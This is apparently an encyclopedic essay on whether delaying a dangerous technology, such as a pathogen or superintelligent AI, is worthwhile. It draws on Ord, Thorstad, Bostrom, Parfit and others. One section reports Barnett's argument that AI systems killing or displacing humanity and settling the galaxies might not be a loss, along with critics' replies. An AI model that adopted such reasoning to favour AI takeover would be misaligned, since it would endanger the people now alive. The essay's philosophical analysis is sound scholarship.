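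If humanity's end time is exogenous, as when the sun burns out, speeding up progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with one at the final, presumably higher, quality. If it is endogenous, as when some future invention causes extinction, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses a year at today's quality and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

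The mathematics is in a book chapter by Ord, *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*. Let *v*₀ be the value of a year of human life as a whole today, *v*_end its value in the final year, and *t* the number of years by which progress advances. Call the value of the next *t* years *A*, the value of everything from then until the end *B*, and the value of the *t* years that would have followed if humanity had not ended *C*. Without the advance, the future is worth *A* + *B*. With it, the future is worth *B* + *C* if the end stays where it was, and only *B* if the end moves. For a small *t*, *A* is about *v*₀*t* and *C* is about *v*_end*t*, so:

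- with an exogenous end, the advance is worth about (*v*_end − *v*₀)*t*;
- with an endogenous end, it is worth about −*v*₀*t*.

Ord notes that the same formulas cover delays if *t* is negative. Suppose the final year would be three times as good as a year today. With an exogenous end, a ten-year delay adds ten years at today's level and removes ten at the final level, for a net loss equal to 20 present-day years. With an endogenous end, it adds ten years at today's level and removes none.

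Ord's fixed date is when humanity ends, so delay wastes some of the time available, whereas the fixed date in the vaccine example is when the danger ends, so delay reduces the time at risk.

Ord's argument also concerns progress as a whole. If all progress slowed together, the vaccine would arrive late too, and the delay would not shorten the dangerous period. Ord treats advancing some kinds of progress relative to others as a different intervention, which could greatly change how long humanity lasts. The laboratory's refusal is closer to this second intervention, since it holds back a single technology.

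Ord points out that if humanity's end is a matter of chance, an advance might avoid the risk humanity would have faced in the years it skips. This could make the advance worthwhile even if all later risks come sooner too. Conversely, a delay adds more years of today's risks.

Ord's essay doesn't establish that delay is good. He says he is not arguing that advancing progress is bad, and he does not try to settle whether humanity's end is more likely to be exogenous or endogenous. His argument is also compatible with the claim that progress is better than stasis. Historians have evidence that progress has improved lives, but Ord objects that this evidence can't show whether progress has also brought humanity's end closer.

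The loss from a delay could be small compared with the effect of a change in the probability of extinction. In the chapter, Ord estimates that for a species with a million years ahead of it, advancing progress by one year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving near-term risks. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay does about as much harm as a 1 in 100,000 increase in the risk. The delay in the vaccine example improves the chance of survival by thousands of times that amount. But this comparison depends heavily on humanity having a million years ahead of it, which it probably won't if serious risks continue.

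### What a lower risk is worth if danger continues

The philosopher David Thorstad develops this problem in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model by Ord. Let *v* be the value of a century of human existence and *r* the risk of extinction in each century, and suppose that both stay the same for ever. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next as well with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

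*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent per century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival brings this century's value, *v*, plus a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and these add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

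*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The gain from halving this century's risk is the same whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20 per cent risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2 per cent risk raises the chance by only one point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than one extra century.

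By the same reasoning, removing all risk for a shorter period, such as ten years, adds ten years to expected survival. A ten-year delay therefore adds about ten years to the average wait for a catastrophe if the danger never ends.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If the value of a century grows linearly, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the gain rises to *fv*/*r*. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth half a century when the risk is 20 per cent, and 50 centuries when it is 0.2 per cent. With constant value and a 20 per cent risk, even cutting the risk by 10 per cent in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century. In these models, a high and persistent risk limits what any reduction can achieve, although people who think the risks are very high often conclude that reducing them is overwhelmingly important.

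Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises an estimate by Bostrom, who imagines a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years and calculates that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that the reduction is in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must be below about two in a million in every century. Refusing to develop a technology today might affect the risk in this century, but it can hardly control the risk in the year 500,000.

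He also argues that such estimates ignore background risk. If the total risk per century is *r* = *b* + *n*, where *b* is the risk from biology and *n* the risk from everything else, cutting *b* by 1 per cent lowers the total only to 0.99*b* + *n*. If *n* is large, humanity will probably meet some other catastrophe within a few centuries anyway, so it has less of a future to gain by avoiding a biological one.

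Thorstad applies this to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1 per cent. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and one of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Assuming a total risk of 20 per cent per century, Thorstad gets $7,100 to $20,000, or $35,000 to $100,000 if the spending lowers the risk for only one century. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. If the total risk is instead 1 per cent per century, the cost stays at $18 to $50, but it still rises to between $1,800 and $5,000 if the spending lowers the risk for only one century.

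In the laboratory's case, suppose that ten years of safety research would halve a one-off risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent, and that going without the technology for that decade would lose the equivalent of ten years. If other dangers pose a background risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth about four centuries, so the five-point reduction is worth about 20 years. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent per century, the same reduction is worth about 50 centuries. The delay is worthwhile in both cases, but only narrowly at the higher background risk. At that level, a reduction from 10 to 9 per cent would be worth about four years, less than the ten lost by waiting.

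### The time of perils

People who think existential risk is high now often reply that it will eventually fall. The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that the risk will stay high for several centuries, then drop to a low level if humanity survives that long.

In Thorstad's version, the risk is *r* per century for *N* centuries and a much lower amount afterwards. Let *S* be the value of a future at the lower risk. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

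*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1)*S*.

The first part is the gain during the perilous period, and it is always less than *v*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future. That part can be very large, but it shrinks quickly as the perilous period gets longer. For a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk, Thorstad obtains these values, in centuries like the present one:

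| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares someone who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend a great deal on reducing the danger. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

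Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to yearly risks and to measures whose effects last for different lengths of time. In one example, the risk is 0.2229 per cent a year for a century, or 20 per cent in total, and 0.01 per cent a year after that, in a world that lasts at most 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years is worth about 29 years of present-day value. If the higher risk continued for ever, the same measure would be worth about two and a half years. The laboratory's refusal is also temporary, so its value likewise depends on whether a safer period follows the dangerous one.

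Thorstad considers three reasons for expecting that safety and finds none convincing. Sagan and Ord suggest that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad objects that they say little about how this would happen or how it would reduce risk so sharply. Greater international unity, for example, might lead governments to count everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But for a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, that would multiply the importance its government gives to existential risk by at most 20. For China or India, with more than 15 per cent each, it would multiply it by less than seven. He thinks the hypothesis needs a much larger change.

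A second reason comes from a 2020 model by Aschenbrenner, in which risk rises at first and then falls as societies grow rich enough to spend more on safety. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but notes that the model treats consumption as the source of danger. Most people who worry about engineered pandemics or AI think the danger comes from technology, which would also be needed for protection. Research on deflecting asteroids, for instance, could help people steer one towards Earth. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally between consumption and safety, but each country has an incentive to let others pay for safety.

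The third reason is that humanity might spread to other planets. That would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks make up a tiny part of the one-in-six total existential risk that Ord estimates for this century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligence or from scientists determined to spread a pathogen. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but we won't have them for millennia.

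*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), an earlier version of the argument, called the hypothesis "probably false". The later paper says only that it is not well supported. It also sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, for example by putting one capable system in charge of managing every other risk. That possibility matters for an AI laboratory. If its machine would end the dangerous period, every year of delay adds another dangerous year, so the delay reduces total risk only if the research done in that year lowers the machine's own risk by more than the extra year adds.

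A technology might also begin a time of perils. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of science against the dangers of such a period, and compares a period that starts next year with one that starts in 15 years. The later start raises the break-even level of danger, at which the benefits of science equal its harms, by about 17 per cent. The starting date makes almost no difference at the level of danger implied by the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. It matters more at the level implied by domain experts' forecasts, but not enough to change the paper's main conclusions.

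### Discounting a postponed harm

Economists usually give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a harm ten years away counts for 1/1.03¹⁰, or 74 per cent, of the same harm today. At 1 per cent it counts for 91 per cent, and at 5 per cent for 61 per cent. At the 3 per cent rate, then, delaying a catastrophe by ten years reduces the weight given to its harm by about a quarter, even if the delay saves no one and leaves the probability unchanged.

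The same discount rate also shrinks the benefits. Suppose the machine has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a benefit *G* and a 10 per cent chance of causing a harm *H*, and that neither depends on when it arrives. Building it now is worth 0.9*G* − 0.1*H*, and building it in ten years is worth 74 per cent of that. The delay therefore shrinks the total by about a quarter, whether it is a gain or a loss. If it is a loss, never building the machine would avoid all of it. So discounting alone cannot justify delaying a machine that is worth building.

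Whether to discount a catastrophe because it comes later depends on the reason for discounting. Ord accepts that later money should often count for less, because people can invest money in the meantime and later recipients will probably be richer, but neither reason applies to deaths. Like most moral philosophers, he rejects pure time preference, which gives well-being less weight simply because it comes later. He cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others. He says that if advancing progress were good only because of impatience, it would benefit people today by taking from people in the future. An argument for delay that relied on the same impatience would face a similar objection, since it would treat the deaths as less bad only because they happened to later people.

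The remaining reason to discount a later harm is uncertainty about whether anyone will still be alive. Thorstad notes that high existential risk reduces the expected value of the far future even without pure time preference. Over ten years the effect is small. A risk of 20 per cent per century, or about 0.22 per cent a year, reduces the expected size of a harm ten years away by roughly 2 per cent. Even that reduction is not a benefit of the delay, because it reflects the chance that some other catastrophe will have killed the victims first.

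## Whether a later catastrophe is better than an earlier one

Removing a burst appendix from a woman of 30 only postpones her death, perhaps by fifty years, but nobody thinks the operation is pointless for that reason. So the third premise of the argument against refusing, that changing the date of a harm does not make it smaller, is false in her case. It could still be true of a whole species. To test it separately from the second premise, we can suppose that the laboratory's refusal changes only the date of the catastrophe, not its probability.

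Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, apparently because we are not around to experience it. Handfield, in *A good exit*, replies that death harms people when it deprives them of benefits they would otherwise have had, even if they are not there to notice. The comparison is always with dying later, because nobody can avoid death forever. The value of a postponement therefore depends on its length. If a surgeon saves a woman who would die of a heart attack a week after the operation anyway, the surgeon has given her one more week of life.

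Humanity is in a similar position. The stars will eventually burn out and leave the universe uninhabitable, so, as Handfield points out, the alternative to extinction soon is extinction later. But the woman enjoys her fifty years herself, whereas if humanity lasts an extra thousand years, the people who enjoy them are not alive today, and most of them would never have existed otherwise. Anyone who extends the surgeon's reasoning to the species has to explain who benefits from the extra time, or how it can be good without benefiting anyone. A ten-year delay is an easier case, because most of the people who would benefit are already alive.

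### Lenman's argument that the date does not matter

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an abstract, impersonal perspective, one that belongs to no particular generation, it does not matter when humanity disappears. The argument needs three premises:

1. Humanity will die out at some time.
2. The evils that extinction brings to the last generation will happen to some generation, whenever extinction comes.
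3. More generations are not in themselves better than fewer.

If all three are true, an observer with no stake in any generation has no reason to prefer one date to another. Handfield quotes Lenman's cautious claim that the timing "makes no very obvious difference" from an impersonal standpoint.

Lenman thinks it reasonable to want successors who will remember us and our work, much as people want children. Handfield reports that Lenman compares the last generation to an infertile couple. A couple who planned on children and cannot have them lose some of their most cherished hopes, and a generation that learns it will be the last loses something similar. Lenman adds that the wish for successors can be outweighed, especially if they would suffer badly. So people have reasons to postpone extinction, but these reasons concern their own generation's place in history, and any other generation would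 have had the same reasons in its own case.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it achieves little alone, since every surgical patient will also die at some time.

The second premise describes the kind of evil that extinction brings but not the amount. The last generation might be 8 billion people who die in a pandemic, or a few thousand who grow old after births have stopped. An impartial observer should care when extinction happens if the timing affects which of these occurs.

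Even if the amount is the same, Handfield finds an asymmetry in favour of delay. Suppose a refusal makes generation B the last generation instead of generation A. Generation A benefits because its projects have people to continue them. Generation B suffers the misfortune of being last, but it would not have existed without the refusal, so the refusal has not made its members worse off. Delay therefore benefits some people without making anyone worse off, whatever date extinction would otherwise have had. But Handfield also notes that this kind of reasoning does not account for suffering among future people. Even if generation B were born into a famine, nobody would count as worse off.

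### Why survival might matter

On the total view, Lenman's third premise is false. An extra generation of people with lives worth living adds the same amount to total well-being whether or not humanity dies out afterwards.

This reply has some uncomfortable consequences. If survival matters because it adds happy lives, then it is no worse for trillions of people to live all at once and then die out than for the same number to live over a much longer time. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, discusses this objection, which the philosopher Johann Frick calls the Argument from Additional Lives. The philosopher Owen Clifton raises another problem in an abstract published by Queen's University. A dystopia with enough people might contain more net happiness than a utopia, yet only the loss of the utopia seems terrible.

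Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts the total view's answer with the view that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it does for anyone. The right response to something of final value is to cherish and protect it, which does not require wanting more of it. People can want the Great Sphinx of Giza to stay standing without wanting a second one. Similarly, people could have a reason to keep humanity going for longer without any reason to increase the population.

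Finneron-Burns uses the Sphinx as an illustration but thinks it is a poor comparison, because humans die. Humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. Anyone who wants to preserve humanity therefore has to want at least some new people, though it is unclear how many. This weakens the contrast with the total view but doesn't remove it, because someone who replaces dead trees to preserve a forest still has no reason to plant as many as possible.

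Frick's account gives little guidance about a delay of ten years. Suppose a museum can rescue a painting from a fire, but knows that another fire will destroy it ten years later. The museum still has a reason to rescue it, though presumably a weaker one than if the painting would last for centuries. Humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, and if its long history and future are what matter, ten more years add very little. Frick also holds that humanity's value is a reason for it to survive in a flourishing state, so ten years of dread before a known catastrophe would count for less than ten years of flourishing.

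In *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) starts from what people care about now. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects few people to be indifferent, or to add up the happiness and misery that the collision would prevent before deciding whether to mind. He thinks most would feel what he calls profound dismay, because valuing something normally includes wanting it to last.

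He argues that many activities would also lose their point. Someone working on a cure for cancer would have reason to stop, both because the cure may be decades away and because even an immediate cure would help people only for a short time. Much other scientific work, political activism and construction would be vulnerable in the same way. On this view, the value of a delay depends on how long people's projects take. If the catastrophe would otherwise come in ten years, a ten-year delay could save a project that needs fifteen years but would do little for one that needs a century. Whether a delay saves a project also depends partly on what people expect, and in the laboratory's case nobody knows whether a catastrophe is coming.

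Scheffler's explanation is largely compatible with Lenman's conclusion, since it concerns what matters to people living at a certain time. Cholbi discusses the two together and argues that people can rationally hope for humanity to continue even if they lack the particular outlook Scheffler describes. Total utilitarians and Frick disagree with Lenman more directly, because they think an observer outside every generation would also have a reason to prefer the later date.

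Some philosophers think the earlier catastrophe is preferable. Stoner (2024), in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, imagines an explorer stranded on a planet whose gentle, intelligent crustaceans are dying because her brain waves disrupt their metabolism. She starves herself to save them, and Stoner thinks she is right to do so. He argues that humanity is in a relevantly similar position on Earth, given the species it has already driven to extinction. By this reasoning, delaying human extinction by ten years would add ten years of damage. But Stoner proposes that people stop having children, which is very different from letting someone kill the people already alive. A pandemic that spared other animals would meet his environmental aim, whereas an uncontrolled machine might destroy them too.

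### Ten years on different views

The main views are easier to compare in a simplified world. It has 9 billion people, 100 million of each age, and without a catastrophe everyone lives to exactly 90. Each year, 100 million people are born and 100 million die. The catastrophe kills everyone, either today or in ten years, and every year of life is equally good.

If the catastrophe comes today, the 9 billion victims lose an average of 45 years each, or 405 billion years in total. If it comes in ten years, the oldest billion die of old age first, after living an average of five more years, and the other 8 billion live ten more years each. The delay gives people now alive 85 billion extra years of life. A billion children born during the delay also live an average of five years before the catastrophe, which adds another 5 billion years.

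| View | Effect of the ten-year delay |
|---|---|
| Total view | Gain of 90 billion years of life |
| Average view | Slight rise in the average lifetime |
| Person-affecting view, present people only | Gain of 85 billion years |
| Person-affecting view, everyone who will exist, comparing each person's life with and without the delay | Gain of 85 billion years, with nobody worse off |
| Person-affecting view, everyone who will exist, adding up what the victims lose | No difference: 405 billion years lost either way |
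| Adding happy lives has no value | Gain of 85 billion years |

On the average view, an outcome is better if the average lifetime well-being of everyone who ever lives is higher. The delay raises the average because a billion more people complete a full life before the catastrophe, while the catastrophe cuts short the same number of lives. If 100 billion people had already lived to 90 before the present generation, the average lifespan would rise by about 12 days. If the extra decade were miserable enough, average well-being would fall instead. Handfield mentions the well-known absurdity that the average view can rank adding one person whose life is not worth living above adding many people whose lives are modestly good.

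The person-affecting views that include future people give different results because they treat the billion new children differently. One version compares how well off each person is with and without the delay. The children are not worse off with the delay, since they would never have lived without it, so this version counts only the gain to people already alive. The other version adds up the years of life lost by all the catastrophe's victims. The children lose 85 billion years, which exactly offsets the reduction in everyone else's losses. This equality illustrates Lenman's second premise, but it depends on the population staying constant. In a growing population, the later catastrophe would cause a greater total loss of years than the earlier one.

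Many people think we have a moral reason to make existing people happier, but none to create new people just because they would be happy. Frick's article discusses this view as the intuition of neutrality. On this view, the lives of the new children do not count in favour of the delay, but the extra years for existing people still do. The philosopher John Broome objects that this neutrality is "greedy". If adding people makes an outcome neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good, then adding enough of them can cancel a real loss. If a delay made existing people worse off but also brought a billion children into existence, it might then not count as worse overall.

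Handfield calls a theory pessimistic if it implies that a typical additional life makes the world worse. One example is negative utilitarianism, the view that we should aim only to reduce suffering. On a pessimistic theory, the later catastrophe is worse because more suffering happens before it. Few people who advise the laboratory to go ahead have such a theory in mind.

So the third premise is false on most of these views if life during the delay is worth living. The remaining question is how much difference a ten-year delay makes.

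### Delays longer than a lifetime

A ten-year delay is as good as prevention for someone who is 85 and will die at 90, because the catastrophe comes after her death. A 20-year-old who would otherwise live to 90 gains ten years from the delay but still dies 60 years early.

In the simplified world, people with less than *D* years left get all their remaining years from a delay of *D* years, and everyone else gets *D*. The average gain for people now alive, for any delay of up to 90 years, is

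*D* − *D*²/180 years.

Preventing the catastrophe would give them 45 years each on average.

| Delay | Average gain for people now alive | Share of the gain from prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.4 years | 21% |
| 30 years | 25 years | 56% |
| 60 years | 40 years | 89% |
| 90 years or more | 45 years | 100% |

If only the lifespans of people now alive matter, there is no reason to prefer permanent prevention to a 90-year delay. The objection that refusing to develop the technology "only" delays the danger therefore fails for a delay that long. The objection is stronger for a ten-year delay, which is worth about a fifth as much as prevention.

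However, people now alive may care about more than their own lifespans. In the Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that in one specific sense the survival of the human race matters more to us than our own. If he is right, a catastrophe in 91 years would still damage the lives of people who had died before it, because much of what they worked for would come to nothing. Hiller argues that Scheffler's reasoning is fallacious. But if people care even somewhat about what happens after their deaths, prevention is better for them than a delay of exactly one lifetime.

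The figures above assume that the catastrophe is certain. If its probability is 10 per cent with or without a delay, a ten-year delay gives people now alive an average of 0.94 more years each. They lose from the delay on average if waiting for the technology's benefits in the other 90 per cent of cases deprives them of the equivalent of more than about a year of life each. Delaying a medical technology that would add a few years to most people's lives could easily cause a loss that large, because many would die before it arrived, but delaying a method for making pandemic pathogens probably would not.

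### People who would not otherwise have existed

A ten-year delay also changes who is born. Johnson describes how small events can affect when a couple conceives, and so which child they have. A driver might change lanes in front of a prospective parent, the stock market might move, or polluted air might make somebody's eyes water. The effects spread as different people meet and marry, until eventually everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have existed. The decision whether to build a powerful technology would presumably have this effect sooner than a change of lanes.

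Derek Parfit named and explored the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his Risky Policy case, a community has to choose between two energy policies. Both are safe for at least three centuries, but one involves burying nuclear waste that will stay radioactive for thousands of years. The community chooses that policy because it gives people a somewhat higher standard of living over the next century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people whose lives had been worth living.

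Choosing the risky policy seems clearly wrong, but it is hard to identify anyone the choice made worse off. Over several centuries, the policy affected who met whom and when they had children, so the victims would never have been born if the community had chosen the safe policy. A person-affecting view that compares each person's life under the two policies therefore provides no objection to the risky one.

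Parfit concluded that the objection to the Risky Policy is just as strong as it would be if the same people were going to exist whichever policy the community chose. He also considered the argument that the policy violates its victims' rights, and answered that people who are glad to be alive might waive those rights if they knew that their existence depended on the policy.

The problem affects arguments both for and against the laboratory's refusal. If the laboratory refuses and the catastrophe comes ten years later, a billion of the victims in the simplified world are children who would not have existed without the refusal, so nobody can say that it made them worse off. For the same reason, someone who defends the refusal cannot count the children's short lives as a benefit to them, unless existing can benefit a person. The other 8 billion victims were already alive when the laboratory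 decided, so the ordinary reasoning about postponing a death applies to them. After a fifty-year delay, 5 billion of the 9 billion victims would have been born since the refusal, and after ninety years all of them would have been.

### Passing the danger on

A delay can also seem unfair. When the laboratory refuses, people now alive gain 85 billion years of life, and people born later lose the same amount in a catastrophe they had no part in choosing. A generation that keeps itself safe by leaving a danger to its children looks selfish, even if the children would not have existed otherwise.

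The Risky Policy is a good example of this kind of selfishness, but Parfit's community creates the danger for a higher standard of living, whereas the laboratory declines to create it and gives up whatever it would have gained. If somebody else builds the technology ten years later, that developer exposes the children to the danger. The laboratory could be at fault for failing to protect them, but building the technology immediately would be a strange way to do so, because it would expose everyone now alive to the same risk and might prevent the children from being born.

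Lack of consent is also an objection to building now. Almost nobody alive today has agreed to the project except the laboratory's staff and funders, and small children can't agree to it any more than people not yet born can. Waiting may give more people a say. In the simplified world, 1 billion people now aged 8 to 17 would reach adulthood during a ten-year delay and could vote or campaign before the next developer went ahead, though the billion children born in the meantime would still have no say.

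The unfairness is easier to see when present people gain by leaving the danger to later people. Suppose the laboratory refuses to build a pathogen but sells its research notes, which let another laboratory build it in ten years. The first laboratory then profits from a risk it has shifted onto others. A milder version of the same complaint would apply to a country that halted development for ten years but spent nothing on safety in that time, because it would leave its successors with a problem it could have helped to solve.

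If every generation postpones the danger for ninety years, no generation suffers the catastrophe, though each might blame the previous one for passing on the problem. Handfield's asymmetry gives each generation a reason to postpone it again. The first postponement seems to have some value even if it does not guarantee a second, but relying on a second would be unwise if postponing becomes harder each time.

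### Astronomical waste

On the total view, these effects on a few billion people are tiny compared with what humanity might achieve over the whole future. Bostrom makes this argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which supposes that advanced technology will let people settle other star systems, where vast numbers could live happily. Until then, stars burn energy that could have supported those people. Even his lower estimate, which assumes biological humans, is that each second of delay loses about 100 trillion potential lives.

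Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of the fastest possible technological progress, because speed is worthless if an existential catastrophe stops people from ever settling the stars. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could realistically cause lasts for years or decades. If the settled future would last somewhat more than a billion years, 1 per cent of it is more than 10 million years. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of over 10 million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point.

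At that exchange rate, a ten-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by one-millionth of a percentage point. On the total view, the right decision about the laboratory therefore depends heavily on whether the second premise is true. If the delay leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged and the technology would hasten the settlement of space, refusing loses vastly more life than the 90 billion years it would add if the catastrophe happened. But if the delay reduces the risk even slightly, refusing is clearly right. On this reasoning, whether a later catastrophe is better than an earlier one hardly affects the decision.

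Bostrom's exchange rate between risk and delay assumes that the future will end at a date that delay doesn't change, which Ord calls an exogenous end time. It also assumes that humanity will be safe for a very long time once it survives the present danger. Thorstad's objections to Bostrom's other estimates apply here too. At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, a reduction of one percentage point is worth only about five years of delay.

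Someone who rejects the total view also has little reason to accept the argument. People now alive lose nothing if potential lives in distant galaxies never exist, but most of them would die during a delay of even a century. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom works out the timing of superintelligent AI from the point of view of existing people.

### Barnett's objections to delaying AI

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, has criticised using this reasoning to justify delaying AI. He says the standard case has two steps: even a small reduction in existential risk outweighs a delay in progress, and delaying AI reduces existential risk by giving people more time for safety research. He thinks the first step works for an asteroid that would wipe out all complex life, but not for a takeover by AI.

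If AI systems killed or displaced humanity, they might build their own civilisation across many galaxies. The future would then still contain an enormous amount of activity, and perhaps of well-being. A utilitarian who counts well-being equally whoever has it should not mind whether humans or AIs settle those galaxies. Barnett compares AIs replacing humans to each generation replacing the last. He suspects that people who call it an existential catastrophe are relying on an unstated preference for the human species.

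Barnett recognises that the comparison with generations leaves out the killing, and he agrees that human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. But he thinks this makes the argument about the interests of those people rather than the astronomical future, and that they also stand to gain a great deal from AI. It might cure diseases and slow ageing, and many people now alive would die during a long delay. He thinks delay would be rational for them if the chance of extinction were very high, such as above 50 per cent, but that speeding up is the more pragmatic choice if they put it below about 15 per cent.

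Critics reply that a civilisation of AI systems would probably be worth less than a human one, because nobody knows whether the systems would be conscious, as humans are. The systems might also care about different things and fill the universe with something that has no value by human standards. Barnett answers that an AI civilisation could instead be better than a human one, and that assuming without evidence that it would be worse is a bias in favour of one's own species. He also asks whose standards the critics mean, since individuals, the present generation and the species all value different things.

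Bostrom's numbers are so large that even a small difference in value between an AI civilisation and a human one could justify a long delay. Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth 90 per cent as much as a human one. Preventing a takeover would then be worth a tenth of what Bostrom's calculation implies, but reducing the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of a million years. The case for delay on these grounds fails only if the AI civilisation would be worth almost exactly as much, or more. Barnett's claim that nobody can tell which is more valuable weakens the case, but it is not a reason to hurry. Waiting would let people learn more about whether AI systems are conscious and what they value before risking a loss of control that they could not reverse.

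Views on survival also differ on whether AI successors could replace humanity. A follower of Scheffler would accept them as a replacement only if they carried on what people now care about. Frick locates the special value of humanity in capacities such as rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and the appreciation of art. Finneron-Burns observes that if humanity consists in its capacities, it could continue without any humans. Machines with all these capacities might then count as humanity's survivors, though most people would hesitate to say so of machines that had killed everyone. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three families of views on extinction. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, such as the deaths involved. On further-loss views, the loss of everything that would have followed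 is also bad. On pro-extinctionist views, the absence of humans would be better. Barnett's objection is directed at further-loss views and does not dispute that the killing itself would be evil.

None of this helps a laboratory that works on pathogens, because a pandemic leaves no successors to settle the stars.

Barnett also objects to accepting large, clear losses for tiny reductions in risk. Delaying a cure for cancer from five years away to fifteen, for example, would mean many more deaths. He would reject a five-year delay to AI that lowered existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider one that lowered it by 10 points. This is partly because the future is uncertain, so he thinks people should generally take a clear benefit sooner when they can. He compares accepting such losses to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger gets someone to hand over money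 by promising an enormous reward with a tiny probability.

Bostrom's exchange rate implies the opposite in the first of these cases. A reduction of 0.001 percentage points would justify a delay of more than 10,000 years, which is 2,000 times as long as the one Barnett rejects. But for people now alive, Barnett's judgement looks reasonable. In the simplified world, where preventing the catastrophe gives them an average of 45 more years each, a reduction of 0.001 percentage points is worth about four hours of life per person, and one of 10 percentage points is worth four and a half years.

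Some supporters of a pause accept this framing but dispute the number. They believe that a five-year delay would lower the risk from AI by 10 percentage points or more, and that any pause should continue until developers have met safety conditions. Barnett finds such a large reduction implausible. The disagreement is about how much safety research and regulation could achieve in five years, and people with the same view of future generations can take either side.

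## Delaying dangerous technologies until defences exist

A delay can lower the probability of catastrophe by letting a defence arrive before the dangerous technology does. A city that will soon have both gas lighting and a fire brigade is safer if the fire brigade comes first. Delaying the gas lighting until the brigade exists would prevent some fires, even though the city eventually gets gas lighting.

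### Differential technological development

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) uses the name "differential technological development" for a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Bostrom thought people probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could still influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore accepted something close to the first premise of the argument against refusing, that the capability will arrive anyway.

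The practice is much older than the name. Sandberg describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

Bostrom returned to the idea in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he also applied it to the order in which two dangerous technologies arrive. A superintelligence might help people control the risks of advanced nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make a superintelligence safe. If both are coming, it may be better for superintelligence to come first. A dangerous technology can therefore be worth having early if it protects people from something worse.

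Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They observe that responsible innovation efforts have mostly tried to shape one technology at a time, and propose looking at how technologies affect one another's risks. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a harmful technology itself less harmful, as equipment that captures carbon dioxide does for a coal power station. Defensive technologies limit the damage it does, as a sea wall does when seas rise. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less harm, as a wind turbine does by supplying electricity with far lower emissions.

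These differences affect what a delay can achieve. A safety technology helps only if developers use it, and a hostile or careless developer may not. A defence can protect people whoever builds the dangerous technology, but it doesn't stop anyone from building it. A substitute may remove the reason for building it. If someone finds a safer way to get the same benefits during the laboratory's ten-year delay, the second developer may lose interest, and the delay will then have prevented the technology from being built.

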